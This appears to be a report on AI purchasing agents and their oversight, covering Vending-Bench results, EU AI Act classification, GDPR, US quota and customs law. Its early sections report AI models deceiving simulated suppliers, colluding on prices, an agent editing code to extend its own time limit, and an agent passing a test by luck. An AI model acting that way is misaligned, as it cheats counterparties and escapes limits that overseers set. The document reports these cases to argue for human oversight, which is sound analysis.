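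Walmart chose in advance which terms the software could trade, such as earlier payment in return for a discount. The suppliers were also smaller ones whose terms Walmart's buyers seldom had time to negotiate, so the alternative was often no negotiation, and a bad deal with one of them would have cost little. The pilot took place before companies had language model agents that could make up their own arguments. Such agents need limits on what they may tell a supplier as well as on what they may accept.

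In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three recent models each ran a simulated vending machine and bought stock from simulated suppliers, and all three deceived those suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices to support its demands and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A cap on price or quantity would not have stopped any of these actions, and each would have made the agent's figures look better.

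Agents can also deal with each other in ways their owners would not permit. In a simulated test last summer, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September did not collude.

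### Results on simulated businesses

These tests come from Vending-Bench, a simulation that measures whether an agent can keep a simple business running for a long time. Backlund and Petersson (*Vending-Bench*, 2025) designed it because language models that handle a single order well often lose track of their work over weeks or months. In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. This version adds dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

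| Model | Average money at the end of the year | Compared with the $500 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

These results date from September 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best model's score, but this figure does not come from a person playing. Each average comes from only five or six runs, and Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an error range of about $1,100 for GPT-6 Astra and $2,100 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so newer models did not always do better.

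The score counts only money, so an agent can score high and still behave unacceptably. A company choosing an agent would want a second score for broken agreements and false statements.

Andon Labs used real money in its latest test. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with no sales and an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent so little. A business needs longer than 77 hours to prove itself, and selling things like translations on a website has little in common with replenishment. But the starting money worked as a spending cap, so no business could have lost much more than its $1,000. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one business, which sold funeral programmes, that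 lost $503.

### Approval, limits, alerts and audits

A person can control an agent's orders by approving each one, setting limits beforehand, responding to alerts or auditing orders later. Approving each order ensures that none is placed without a person's consent, but that person may not check every order carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also cites research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A buyer could likewise approve a plan to "restock coffee" without opening the order.

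Most of this evidence comes from programmers, and some of it is self-reported, so we don't know how often buyers would miss bad orders. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who approve an agent's work gradually lose the skills they need to judge it.

How well each method works depends on the mistake:

| Mistake | Approval of each order | Preset limit | Alert | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
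| A panic order for ten times normal demand | Stops it if the reviewer checks what is already on its way | A quantity cap stops it | Goes off as orders outrun sales | Too late if the supplier has shipped |
| 120 eggs for a café with no stove | Stops it if the reviewer knows the kitchen | A list of permitted products stops it, but a spending cap does not | Goes off if new products trigger one | Finds it after delivery |
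| A banned $260 onion contract | Stops it if the reviewer knows the law | A ban on unusual contracts stops it | Goes off if new contract types trigger one | Finds it after the company has agreed |
| An invented price history | The order looks normal | Caps do not apply | The price looks good | Finds it by comparing the agent's emails with real quotes |

Data & Society examined three of these methods, which it calls steering (setting limits and giving guidance beforehand), real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. The fieldwork took place in a biology laboratory, but its examples apply fairly directly to purchasing.

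A purchasing agent should have no means of changing its own spending cap, because it may try to raise it. Sakana AI built an agent to run scientific experiments and gave it a time limit. When experiments ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The purchasing system or the bank should enforce the cap, and a person outside the agent's control should set it.

An agent can also get around a cap on single orders, even by accident. If it may spend €2,000 on one order, it can spend €10,000 by placing five. A daily cap prevents this and lets the manager calculate the most the agent can commit between audits. With a cap of €5,000 a day and a weekly audit, that is €35,000. If the company can't afford to lose that much, it can lower the cap or audit more often. An order that would exceed the cap can still go to a buyer for approval, so the company can respond to a real surge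 in demand.

Caps don't stop orders that are too small, such as those based on a false stock record, so the company needs alerts for these. A purchasing manager could also watch a chart of units ordered against units sold. For a product with steady sales, the two totals should stay close over a month or so. A growing gap in either direction is a reason to stop the agent and investigate, and the manager can see it without reading any of the agent's reasoning. A researcher used a similar chart to check an agent's analysis of walking flies. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines for the two sides did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

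Errors can also go unnoticed in a simple chart. In the same laboratory, if two programs numbered video frames differently, every label could be off by one frame while the chart still looked right. Similarly, if sales are steady, delivery dates that are all off by a week could go unnoticed.

An audit can check how the agent reached its decision as well as the result. One agent in the laboratory had to calculate the average speed of a group of flies. It used the speed of a single fly, and passed the test only because that fly happened to move at about the average speed. A purchasing agent might report that it chose the cheapest of three suppliers when it had opened only one quote. The order would be right if that supplier happened to be the cheapest, but the agent's next order might not be.

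Such audits are slow. Data & Society describes a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 200 words a minute would take about 36 minutes, roughly as long as it might take a buyer to place the order without the agent. Companies can therefore audit only a sample of orders this thoroughly, and the sample should include some that turned out well.

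The evidence supports letting an agent place orders alone when the products and suppliers are on an approved list, the company can cancel or resell what it buys, and the purchasing system enforces a daily cap. Restocking a warehouse with standard cartons would usually meet these conditions, but a first order from a new supplier, an unusual contract or a negotiation in the agent's own words would not. Even for cartons, the developer should first run the agent at least 30 times on data from the same past weeks and show the manager the worst result, because most of the risk in the Beer Game was not visible in the average.

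## Which supply chain systems must have human oversight by law?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Forecasting, stock ordering and the scoring of supplier companies mostly fall outside that class, so letting an agent order cartons without approval is mostly a business decision. Software that ranks workers, monitors them or assigns them work based on their behaviour is mostly classed as high-risk, and the duties for it start on 2 December 2027. Until then, workers who want a person to review an automated decision have to rely mainly on data protection law, or on newer EU rules if they find work through an app.

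### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, including emotion recognition at work, so a warehouse may not use cameras to judge whether packers are bored or angry, except for medical or safety purposes. High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. At the level below, companies mainly have to be open about using AI. For example, a logistics company in the EU must now tell drivers when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious, even though truck drivers in one experiment engaged less once they knew. The Act adds very little for systems at the lowest level.

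Some ordering software may not count as AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes a definition in which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Forecasting software that uses machine learning fits that definition. A formula that multiplies daily sales by four and subtracts the stock on hand probably doesn't, because people wrote every step.

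A system can be high-risk under product safety law if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, mentions lift door-timing as one of the Commission's examples, and many warehouses have lifts. The requirements for AI in products may still change. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the Commission must adopt further rules on which of these requirements it may limit.

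A system can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, credit scoring, policing and border control, and the European Commission describes the uses in it as exhaustive. Demand forecasting and stock ordering are not listed, so they are not high-risk under Annex III, however much money is at stake. The Act grades systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a cheap program that assigns weekend shifts to shelf-stackers may be high-risk even though one that places €5 million orders for shoes is not.

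The table applies the Commission's draft to supply chain systems. The last column is partly inference from the draft's reasoning.

| System | On the high-risk list? | A change that could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast or stock order | No | Using it to rate the planners |
| Credit check on a supplier company, based on its accounts | No | Scoring the personal finances of a self-employed driver |
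| Comparison of suppliers' tenders | No | Excluding a self-employed bidder because of a score for the person |
| Shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality and ratings | Yes | Using only the hours workers say they are free |
| Work assigned by forklift permit or distance | No | Adding each worker's speed |
| Parcel tracking that alerts only the employee in charge | No | Using the alerts to assess that employee |
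| Suggested delivery areas that couriers can ignore | No | Giving less work to couriers who ignore them |

Whether a supplier-scoring system is high-risk depends partly on whether it assesses a company or a person. A tool that estimates a haulage company's bankruptcy risk from its balance sheets assesses a company. But the employment part of the list also covers self-employed people. The Commission gives the example of a system that ranks outside lawyers by response time and performance ratings. A retailer's system that ranks owner-drivers in the same way would probably be high-risk too. For tenders, the Commission distinguishes judging an offer from judging the person who made it. A buyer's software can compare five quotes for pallet repairs without being high-risk, even if one comes from a sole trader, as long as it doesn't in effect select or exclude the trader as a person.

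### Workers' behaviour and the needs of the job

One of the draft's examples is an AI scheduler at a retail or logistics company. It ranks workers for every slot by their punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and record of accepting or declining shifts. The best performers get the most important shifts. People lower down may get fewer shifts, lower variable pay and less predictable hours, and anyone who declines a "priority offer" drops further in the ranking. The European Commission classes this system as high-risk because it evaluates workers and assigns work based on that evaluation.

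By contrast, a system that assigns work by availability, a required forklift permit or distance from a delivery falls outside the list, provided that it uses only neutral criteria like these and they are not a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. Suppose three warehouse workers are free on Tuesday and two hold a forklift permit. A program that picks the permit holder who lives nearer uses neutral facts. If it instead picks the one who declined fewer shifts last month, it uses behaviour, and that tie-break alone can make the system high-risk.

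In the parcel-tracking example, a courier company's system checks labels and compares each parcel's route with the expected one. When it finds a deviation, it alerts only the employee in charge, who corrects the problem. The Commission regards any monitoring of staff as incidental. If a developer added a weekly report showing the supervisor who mislabels the most parcels, the same data would be used to measure performance.

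Under the Commission's draft, a system belongs on the high-risk list if it either monitors or evaluates workers, even if this has no effect on their pay or hours. Software that automatically rates workers on deliveries per hour is an example. The draft excludes systems used purely for safety, medical reasons or the protection of property. A camera that warns a driver about fatigue can therefore stay off the list, but it may become high-risk if the employer also uses the fatigue readings to judge performance.

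Not all ordinary management decisions count either. Moving a lunch break within a shift is an operational matter as long as the total break time stays the same, while a significant change to regular hours affects the terms of the job. The software that Amazon managers complained about, which moves workers between warehouse areas every few minutes, would be a borderline case in the EU. It resembles the forklift example if it moves whoever is free, but it is closer to the shift scheduler if it chooses workers by how fast they pick items.

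The list may also cover some methods of checking the people who review the AI's decisions. If an AI system scores individual planners by the planted errors they miss or the overrides that lose money, it is evaluating workers' performance, and the company may then have a high-risk system even if its forecasting tool is not one. A manager could avoid this by measuring the whole team or by calculating error rates in an ordinary spreadsheet, although data protection law would still cover any records about individuals.

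### Why adding a reviewer does not change the class

The shift scheduler stays in the high-risk class even if a manager approves every schedule. The European Commission classifies a system by what it is for, and human review doesn't change that. It also counts a decision as the system's work when a person formally makes it but relies significantly on the output. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk, so providing it doesn't remove a system from the class.

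The evidence on reviewers supports this approach. If an approval button were enough to change a system's classification, every vendor could add one, and a manager with 200 schedules to approve might read none of them. The drawback is that a company faces the same classification however careful its reviewers are.

The Act does exempt some listed systems that have little influence on decisions. A provider, the organisation that supplies the system, can claim the exemption if the system only:

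- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding interview times that suit everyone
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of an appraisal
- looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, without replacing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepares material for a later assessment, such as a monthly attendance report built from workers' own time entries.

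The attendance report qualifies because it doesn't score anyone or flag latecomers, which would go beyond preparation. Human involvement can help show that a system's role is this limited, but the provider can't gain the exemption just by requiring a person to click "approve".

The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability or performance. A shift-scheduling system that predicts who will turn up on time is therefore high-risk, whatever the manager does afterwards. A developer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the system into one module that scores workers and another that assigns shifts, because the Commission assesses connected parts together, including linked AI agents. According to Secure Privacy, a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before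 release and register the system in an EU database.

### When a customer becomes the provider

The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities. Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a provider advertises a general assistant for every business task, the assistant may still be classed as high-risk even if the contract forbids using it to rate staff. The European Commission wants any such limit to be clear and consistent in everything the provider publishes.

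*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups object that the draft could cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. The objection is partly valid, since almost any language model can rank warehouse workers if asked. But if a disclaimer were enough to exempt a system, a vendor could promote an assistant to warehouse managers with examples about staff performance and still avoid every duty.

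A customer can take over the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. Suppose a retailer buys a scheduler that uses only availability, then connects it to punctuality records to give reliable workers the best shifts. The retailer has made an ordinary system high-risk and becomes its provider. The same can happen if a shift manager sets up a general AI agent to assign work based on how fast workers pick orders. A company that builds a scheduler for its own warehouses is both provider and deployer, the Act's word for the organisation that uses a system.

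The AI Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the scope provision in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law. A US vendor that sells a shift scheduler to a Dutch supermarket therefore has the same duties as a Dutch vendor.

### What the provider, the deployer and the authorities must do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which psychologists have measured in flight simulators. For the shift scheduler, these requirements might mean showing the manager that a worker ranked low because of three missed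 shifts, and letting the manager correct the record if the worker was in hospital.

Other articles require the provider to manage risks, check its data, test accuracy, write instructions and keep technical records. For workplace software, the provider assesses its own compliance before release, with no outside inspector. A shop chain that buys scheduling software should therefore not treat the provider's declaration of compliance as an independent test.

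Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. The supermarket must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it sees a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. Before using the system at work, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

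Neither article requires a person to approve every shift or catch a set share of errors. A supermarket could let its scheduler publish rotas automatically and still have human oversight if a trained manager watches the results and can change them. Having the manager nominally review 500 rotas in an hour would be harder to defend, since the Act requires effective oversight. The Act doesn't specify how much review is enough, so the company has to work that out.

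Most private employers that use a shift scheduler will not have to prepare a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places this duty mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain financial systems. A supermarket would not normally have this duty, but a postal company might. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is seeking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

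National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. They can demand documents, order a provider to correct a system, and take the system off the market. They can also challenge a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that misclassification can lead to penalties. Workers can complain to the authority directly. It is hard to predict how active the authorities will be. In November 2026, member states were still comparing their experiences of setting up this supervision, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

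A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a retailer with sales of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a courier firm with sales of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The maximum for banned practices, such as emotion recognition at work, is €35 million or 7%. Each member state sets its own detailed penalty rules within these limits.

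### Dates, standards and the unfinished guidelines

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. The European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

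| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on emotion recognition at work, and the original AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to disclose chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as ranking workers for shifts |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, which is useful when the requirement is as general as "effective" oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

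The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems starts on the same two dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Until then, a provider whose scheduling system wrongly cuts the hours of hundreds of workers does not have to report it to a market surveillance authority under these rules.

The European Commission explains in the draft that the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. A supermarket could therefore keep using an old scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, as long as its design doesn't change significantly, while a competitor with a new one would have to meet every requirement. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start date, but it predates the Omnibus, so a company should check the amended article before relying on that date.

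The guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and, after an extension, took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The list in Annex III is already law, and stock forecasting is clearly not on it. It is less certain whether the list covers a borderline system, such as one that moves warehouse staff between areas.

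### What remains of the AI literacy duty

The AI literacy duty is one of the few parts of the Act that affect a planner who uses an ordinary forecasting system. Under the Omnibus, providers and deployers must still take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and others who operate AI for them, taking account of people's technical knowledge, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. But they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

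A company could probably meet this duty by giving planners a short course on what its forecasts include and where they tend to fail. The company doesn't have to show that the planners can then tell a good forecast from a bad one.

### Data protection law and human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

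Closing a courier's account almost certainly counts as significant, because the courier loses the work, while assigning a single late shift probably doesn't. A scheduler's repeated cuts to someone's hours fall somewhere in between. Article 22 doesn't apply to an order for 120 units of milk, because that isn't a decision about a person.

A human reviewer can change whether Article 22 applies, though not how the AI Act classifies a system. If a manager really considers the case and makes the decision, it is no longer based solely on automated processing, but a token review isn't enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber pointed to its staff's involvement, but the court found no proof that this was much more than symbolic. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit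 agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same may apply when a logistics company buys reliability scores for drivers and follows them almost every time.

The drivers' case also shows why a company needs records of its reviews. A written policy of human review is much weaker evidence than a log showing that a reviewer spent 12 minutes on a case, read the driver's explanation and reversed some similar decisions.

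### Stronger rights for couriers

The EU's Platform Work Directive has more specific rules for people who get work through a digital platform, such as food couriers, whether they are employees or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so a courier's legal position depends partly on whether their country met the deadline.

Under the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a courier's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, offer compensation. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, a protection that addresses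 the problem seen in the bonus experiments.

The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. These evaluations can reveal faults that wouldn't show up in a review of one account. For example, if the app records couriers as late whenever a restaurant is slow, a reviewer might restore one courier's account without noticing that hundreds of others have lost shifts for the same reason.

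Warehouse employees do not get these rights unless they also work through a platform. A courier can demand written reasons and a reply within two weeks if an app suspends their account. A packer whose hours are cut by their employer's scheduling software has to rely on the GDPR, national employment law and, from December 2027, the AI Act.

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian delivery company, €5 million under existing rules for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The authority began investigating after press reports that the company had deactivated the account of a courier who died in a road accident during a delivery. It found that Foodinho used automated systems to assign orders and to calculate an "excellence" score that gave some couriers priority in booking shifts. The company lacked the required safeguards,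 including the right to obtain human intervention and contest a decision.

The excellence score closely resembles the shift scheduler in the Commission's draft. A company that uses such a system therefore can't safely wait until December 2027 to introduce human review, because a data protection authority can already fine it under the GDPR.

### Warehouse quotas and automated decisions in the United States

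The main US rules on warehouse quotas come from states, and they apply whether a person or an AI system sets the quota. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and of the discipline they could face for missing it. The law also bans quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

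If software sets a quota of 120 items an hour and each item takes 30 seconds, the quota would probably be unlawful in California because a worker who meets it has no time to go to the toilet. Workers who believe a quota is unlawful can ask for their own recent speed data. But the law doesn't require a person to check the software's quota before the warehouse uses it. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million, saying it had failed to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the finding and appealed.

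California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, which companies already using such systems must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about people, including hiring, dismissal, pay and the assignment of work. A company must tell workers before it uses the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. Workers can sometimes opt out, but a company need not allow this when assigning work if the system does its job without unlawful discrimination.

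These California rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A California warehouse can therefore take its shift scheduler outside the rules by adding a reviewer who meets these conditions, but this would not change the scheduler's classification under the EU's AI Act. Companies have a reason to review decisions carefully under the California rules, but also a reason to describe quick approvals as careful reviews, so regulators will need evidence of what reviewers actually do.

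Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline, and has banned uses of AI that discriminate against protected groups. A warehouse operator with sites in Illinois, California and the Netherlands could have to follow three sets of rules for one shift scheduler. An oversight process that meets the Dutch site's legal duties would probably cover much of what the American sites need, but the company would still have to give the notices each state requires.

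## Who answers for customs entries, supplier checks and medicine records prepared with AI?

Many older laws assign responsibility for an activity, whatever tools a company uses. A US importer answers for the tariff code on its customs entry whether a clerk looked it up or a language model suggested it. A drug manufacturer likewise answers for its product specifications. The EU's AI Act can add duties for some systems, but it doesn't replace existing ones.

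| Activity | Who answers | Required check | Evidence | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US customs entry | Importer of record | Reasonable care over the product's code and value | Entry records, kept for five years | US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) |
| US forced-labour check | Importer | No link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or proof that nobody was forced to work | Documents that trace the goods back to raw materials | CBP |
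| US medicine manufacture | Manufacturer, through its quality unit | Review of specifications, procedures and batch records | Batch records, generally kept until a year after the batch expires | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| EU medicine manufacture | Manufacturer and the "qualified person" who certifies each batch | Compliance of each batch with its authorisation and manufacturing rules | Batch records, kept for at least five years after certification | National medicines authorities |

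### The importer's duty of reasonable care

Under the U.S. Code, the importer of record must use reasonable care when declaring a product's value and its classification, the tariff code that determines its duty. The importer of record is usually the owner or buyer of the goods, but it can be a licensed customs broker whom they appoint. The importer or its agent must certify that each electronic filing is true to the best of their knowledge, and the filing binds them like a signed document. These requirements still apply when software sends the entries overnight.

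The U.S. Customs Service's *Reasonable Care Checklist* (1997) suggests what this care involves, although it isn't binding. It asks whether a knowledgeable person in the company has reviewed the documents, and whether the company knows what it ordered, where it was made and what it is made of. An importer that relies on an expert should also ask about the expert's customs experience and credentials. The checklist predates language models, but an importer could apply the same idea to software by asking the vendor for test results on similar products.

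### One phone film, two codes

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an online listing for packs of "hydrogel" phone screen film made of TPU, a flexible plastic. Experts had given the product the code 3926.90, for other articles of plastics. The researchers' AI system chose 3919.90, under the heading for self-adhesive plastic sheets, film and other flat shapes. A heading that names a product takes priority over a general one, so 3919.90 looks right if the film is self-adhesive.

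The listing, as Zhang and colleagues quote it, does not state that the film has this property. The system inferred it in its first step, when it turned the description into a list of properties, and the rest of its argument depends on that inference. A clerk who checks only the legal reasoning will find nothing wrong, so the clerk also needs the supplier's specification or a sample of the film. If the code is still in doubt, the importer can ask CBP for a ruling before the goods arrive.

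Suppose an importer declares $200,000 of film at a duty rate of 5.3% and the correct code carries 5.8%. The government loses $1,000, which the importer has to pay. The U.S. Code sets the maximum additional penalty at $2,000 for negligence, $4,000 for gross negligence, and the full domestic value of the goods for fraud. If both codes had the same duty rate, the maximum for negligence would be 20% of the dutiable value, or $40,000, even though the government had lost nothing. These penalties apply only if the error was material.

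In a negligence case, the government must prove that the false statement occurred, and the importer must then prove that it was not negligent. A record of how the company chose the code is therefore useful. It could include the product's specification, the software's suggestion, the tariff rule and the reviewer's reasons. eCFR's *§ 163.4 Record retention period* requires importers to keep entry records for five years. Importers can face separate penalties if they fail to produce these records on a lawful demand.

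An importer that finds its own error has a strong reason to report it. If it pays the missing duty and reports the error before learning of a formal investigation, the penalty for negligence or gross negligence cannot exceed the interest on that duty.

The law also excuses clerical errors unless they are part of a pattern of negligence. An electronic system that unintentionally repeats one clerical error does not create such a pattern. This would help a company whose software copied one mistyped digit into 300 entries. It probably wouldn't help if a model chose the wrong heading, because that is a mistake of judgement rather than a typing error.

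### How accurate are AI tariff codes?

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 632 products from a large online marketplace. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) used 200 US customs rulings. The products in those rulings may be harder to classify than everyday ones because importers tend to request rulings when a code is in doubt.

| Test and system | First six digits correct | All ten digits correct |
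|---|---|---|
| HSCodeComp: GPT-5 with product images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| HSCodeComp: GPT-5 as an agent with web search and images | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| HSCodeComp: Zhang and colleagues' system | 64.2% | Not tested |
| ATLAS: a Llama model trained on customs rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |

Running GPT-5 as an agent with web search helped much more with the last four digits than with the first six. This is probably because software can look up the national digits once it has the right six-digit code, while finding that code requires judgement about the product. With written decision rules from human experts, the best agent's ten-digit accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.8%.

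Yang and colleagues put the accuracy of human experts at 95%, but the answer key is in dispute. Zhang and colleagues examined all 226 products on which their system's six-digit code differed from the key. They judged that the tariff rules supported the system's code in 96 cases and the key's in 34. They thought professionals could reasonably disagree on another 83, and found faulty descriptions or labels in the remaining 13. If they are right, at least 15% of the key's codes are doubtful. But when Yang and colleagues had another expert recheck a tenth of the products, that expert disagreed with the key on only 2% of them.

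The audit may overstate the system's accuracy. Another language model judged each case before a human expert confirmed or overruled its answer, which may have influenced the expert. Nobody audited the products on which the system and the key agreed, although both could have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report a corrected accuracy of 85.8%, but adding the paper's 96 favourable cases and 13 faulty ones to the original score gives only 81.5%.

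Even if every borderline case counts as correct, the system was wrong on 34 of 632 products, or 5.4%. In the earlier example of purchase orders, review covered its cost at an error rate of about 1.1%. The costs differ here, but the case for review may be stronger, because a company can classify a product once and repeat any error in hundreds of entries. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so an importer should test its current software on its own products.

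A clerk who chooses from a short list will not catch every error either. The answer key's six-digit code was among the system's top three suggestions for 78.3% of products. For the rest, a clerk would have to reject all three, which is harder than picking the most plausible one. Language models can also invent codes, but software can catch these by checking each code against the official tariff.

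### Brokers and unlicensed software

Many importers pay a customs broker to prepare their entries. eCFR's *Part 111—Customs Brokers*, the online text of the US regulations, requires brokers to exercise due diligence and supervise the work properly. To judge supervision, CBP may consider how often it rejects a broker's filings, how staff are trained and how often a licensed broker audits their work. These factors were written with employees in mind, but a broker that files AI-generated codes without auditing them would find it hard to show proper supervision. If a broker knows that a client has made an error, it must promptly tell the client, advise on how to correct it and keep a record of that advice.

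A company generally needs a broker's licence to handle customs business for others. In a ruling dated 16 January 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applied this to an unlicensed foreign online platform. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, the platform may connect importers with brokers, and its AI tool may suggest tariff codes of up to six digits. The tool may not suggest eight or ten digits to customers who have hired a broker through the platform to enter their goods. The platform also may not use text-recognition software to fill in entry documents.

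The ruling concerned what an unlicensed company may do for other people. CBP objected to the company deciding what data should appear on an entry, whether it extracted the data by hand or automatically. An importer needs no licence to handle its own entries, so it can still use AI for them, and a licensed broker can use AI under its own supervision. Diaz and Pirson (2026) therefore go further than the ruling when they conclude from it, in *Even AI Needs a License*, that AI cannot replace US brokers.

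The six-digit limit also leaves most of the risk of error. In the HSCodeComp test, judged by its disputed answer key, even the best agent got the first six digits wrong for more than a third of products. So a broker who accepts an unlicensed tool's six digits and adds the last four may file a wrong code even though the platform complied with the ruling.

### Forced-labour checks and the burden of proof

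The importer's position is much harder under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which has applied since 21 June 2022. The law presumes that forced labour was used to make any goods produced wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on an official list, and bans their import. It sets no minimum amount, so Xinjiang cotton in the pocket lining can be enough to block a pair of trousers.

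If CBP detains a shipment, the importer can argue that the law does not apply because the goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company. Otherwise, the importer has to answer all of CBP's questions, follow the official guidance on checking suppliers, and provide clear and convincing evidence that nobody was forced to work on the goods. "Clear and convincing" is a higher standard than "more likely than not."

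For a cotton shirt, the importer might need purchase orders, invoices, payment records and transport documents for every step from the cotton farm through the spinning mill to the sewing factory. The quantities also have to match. If a mill bought 10 tonnes of Brazilian cotton and sold 40 tonnes of yarn, the Brazilian invoices cannot account for all the yarn.

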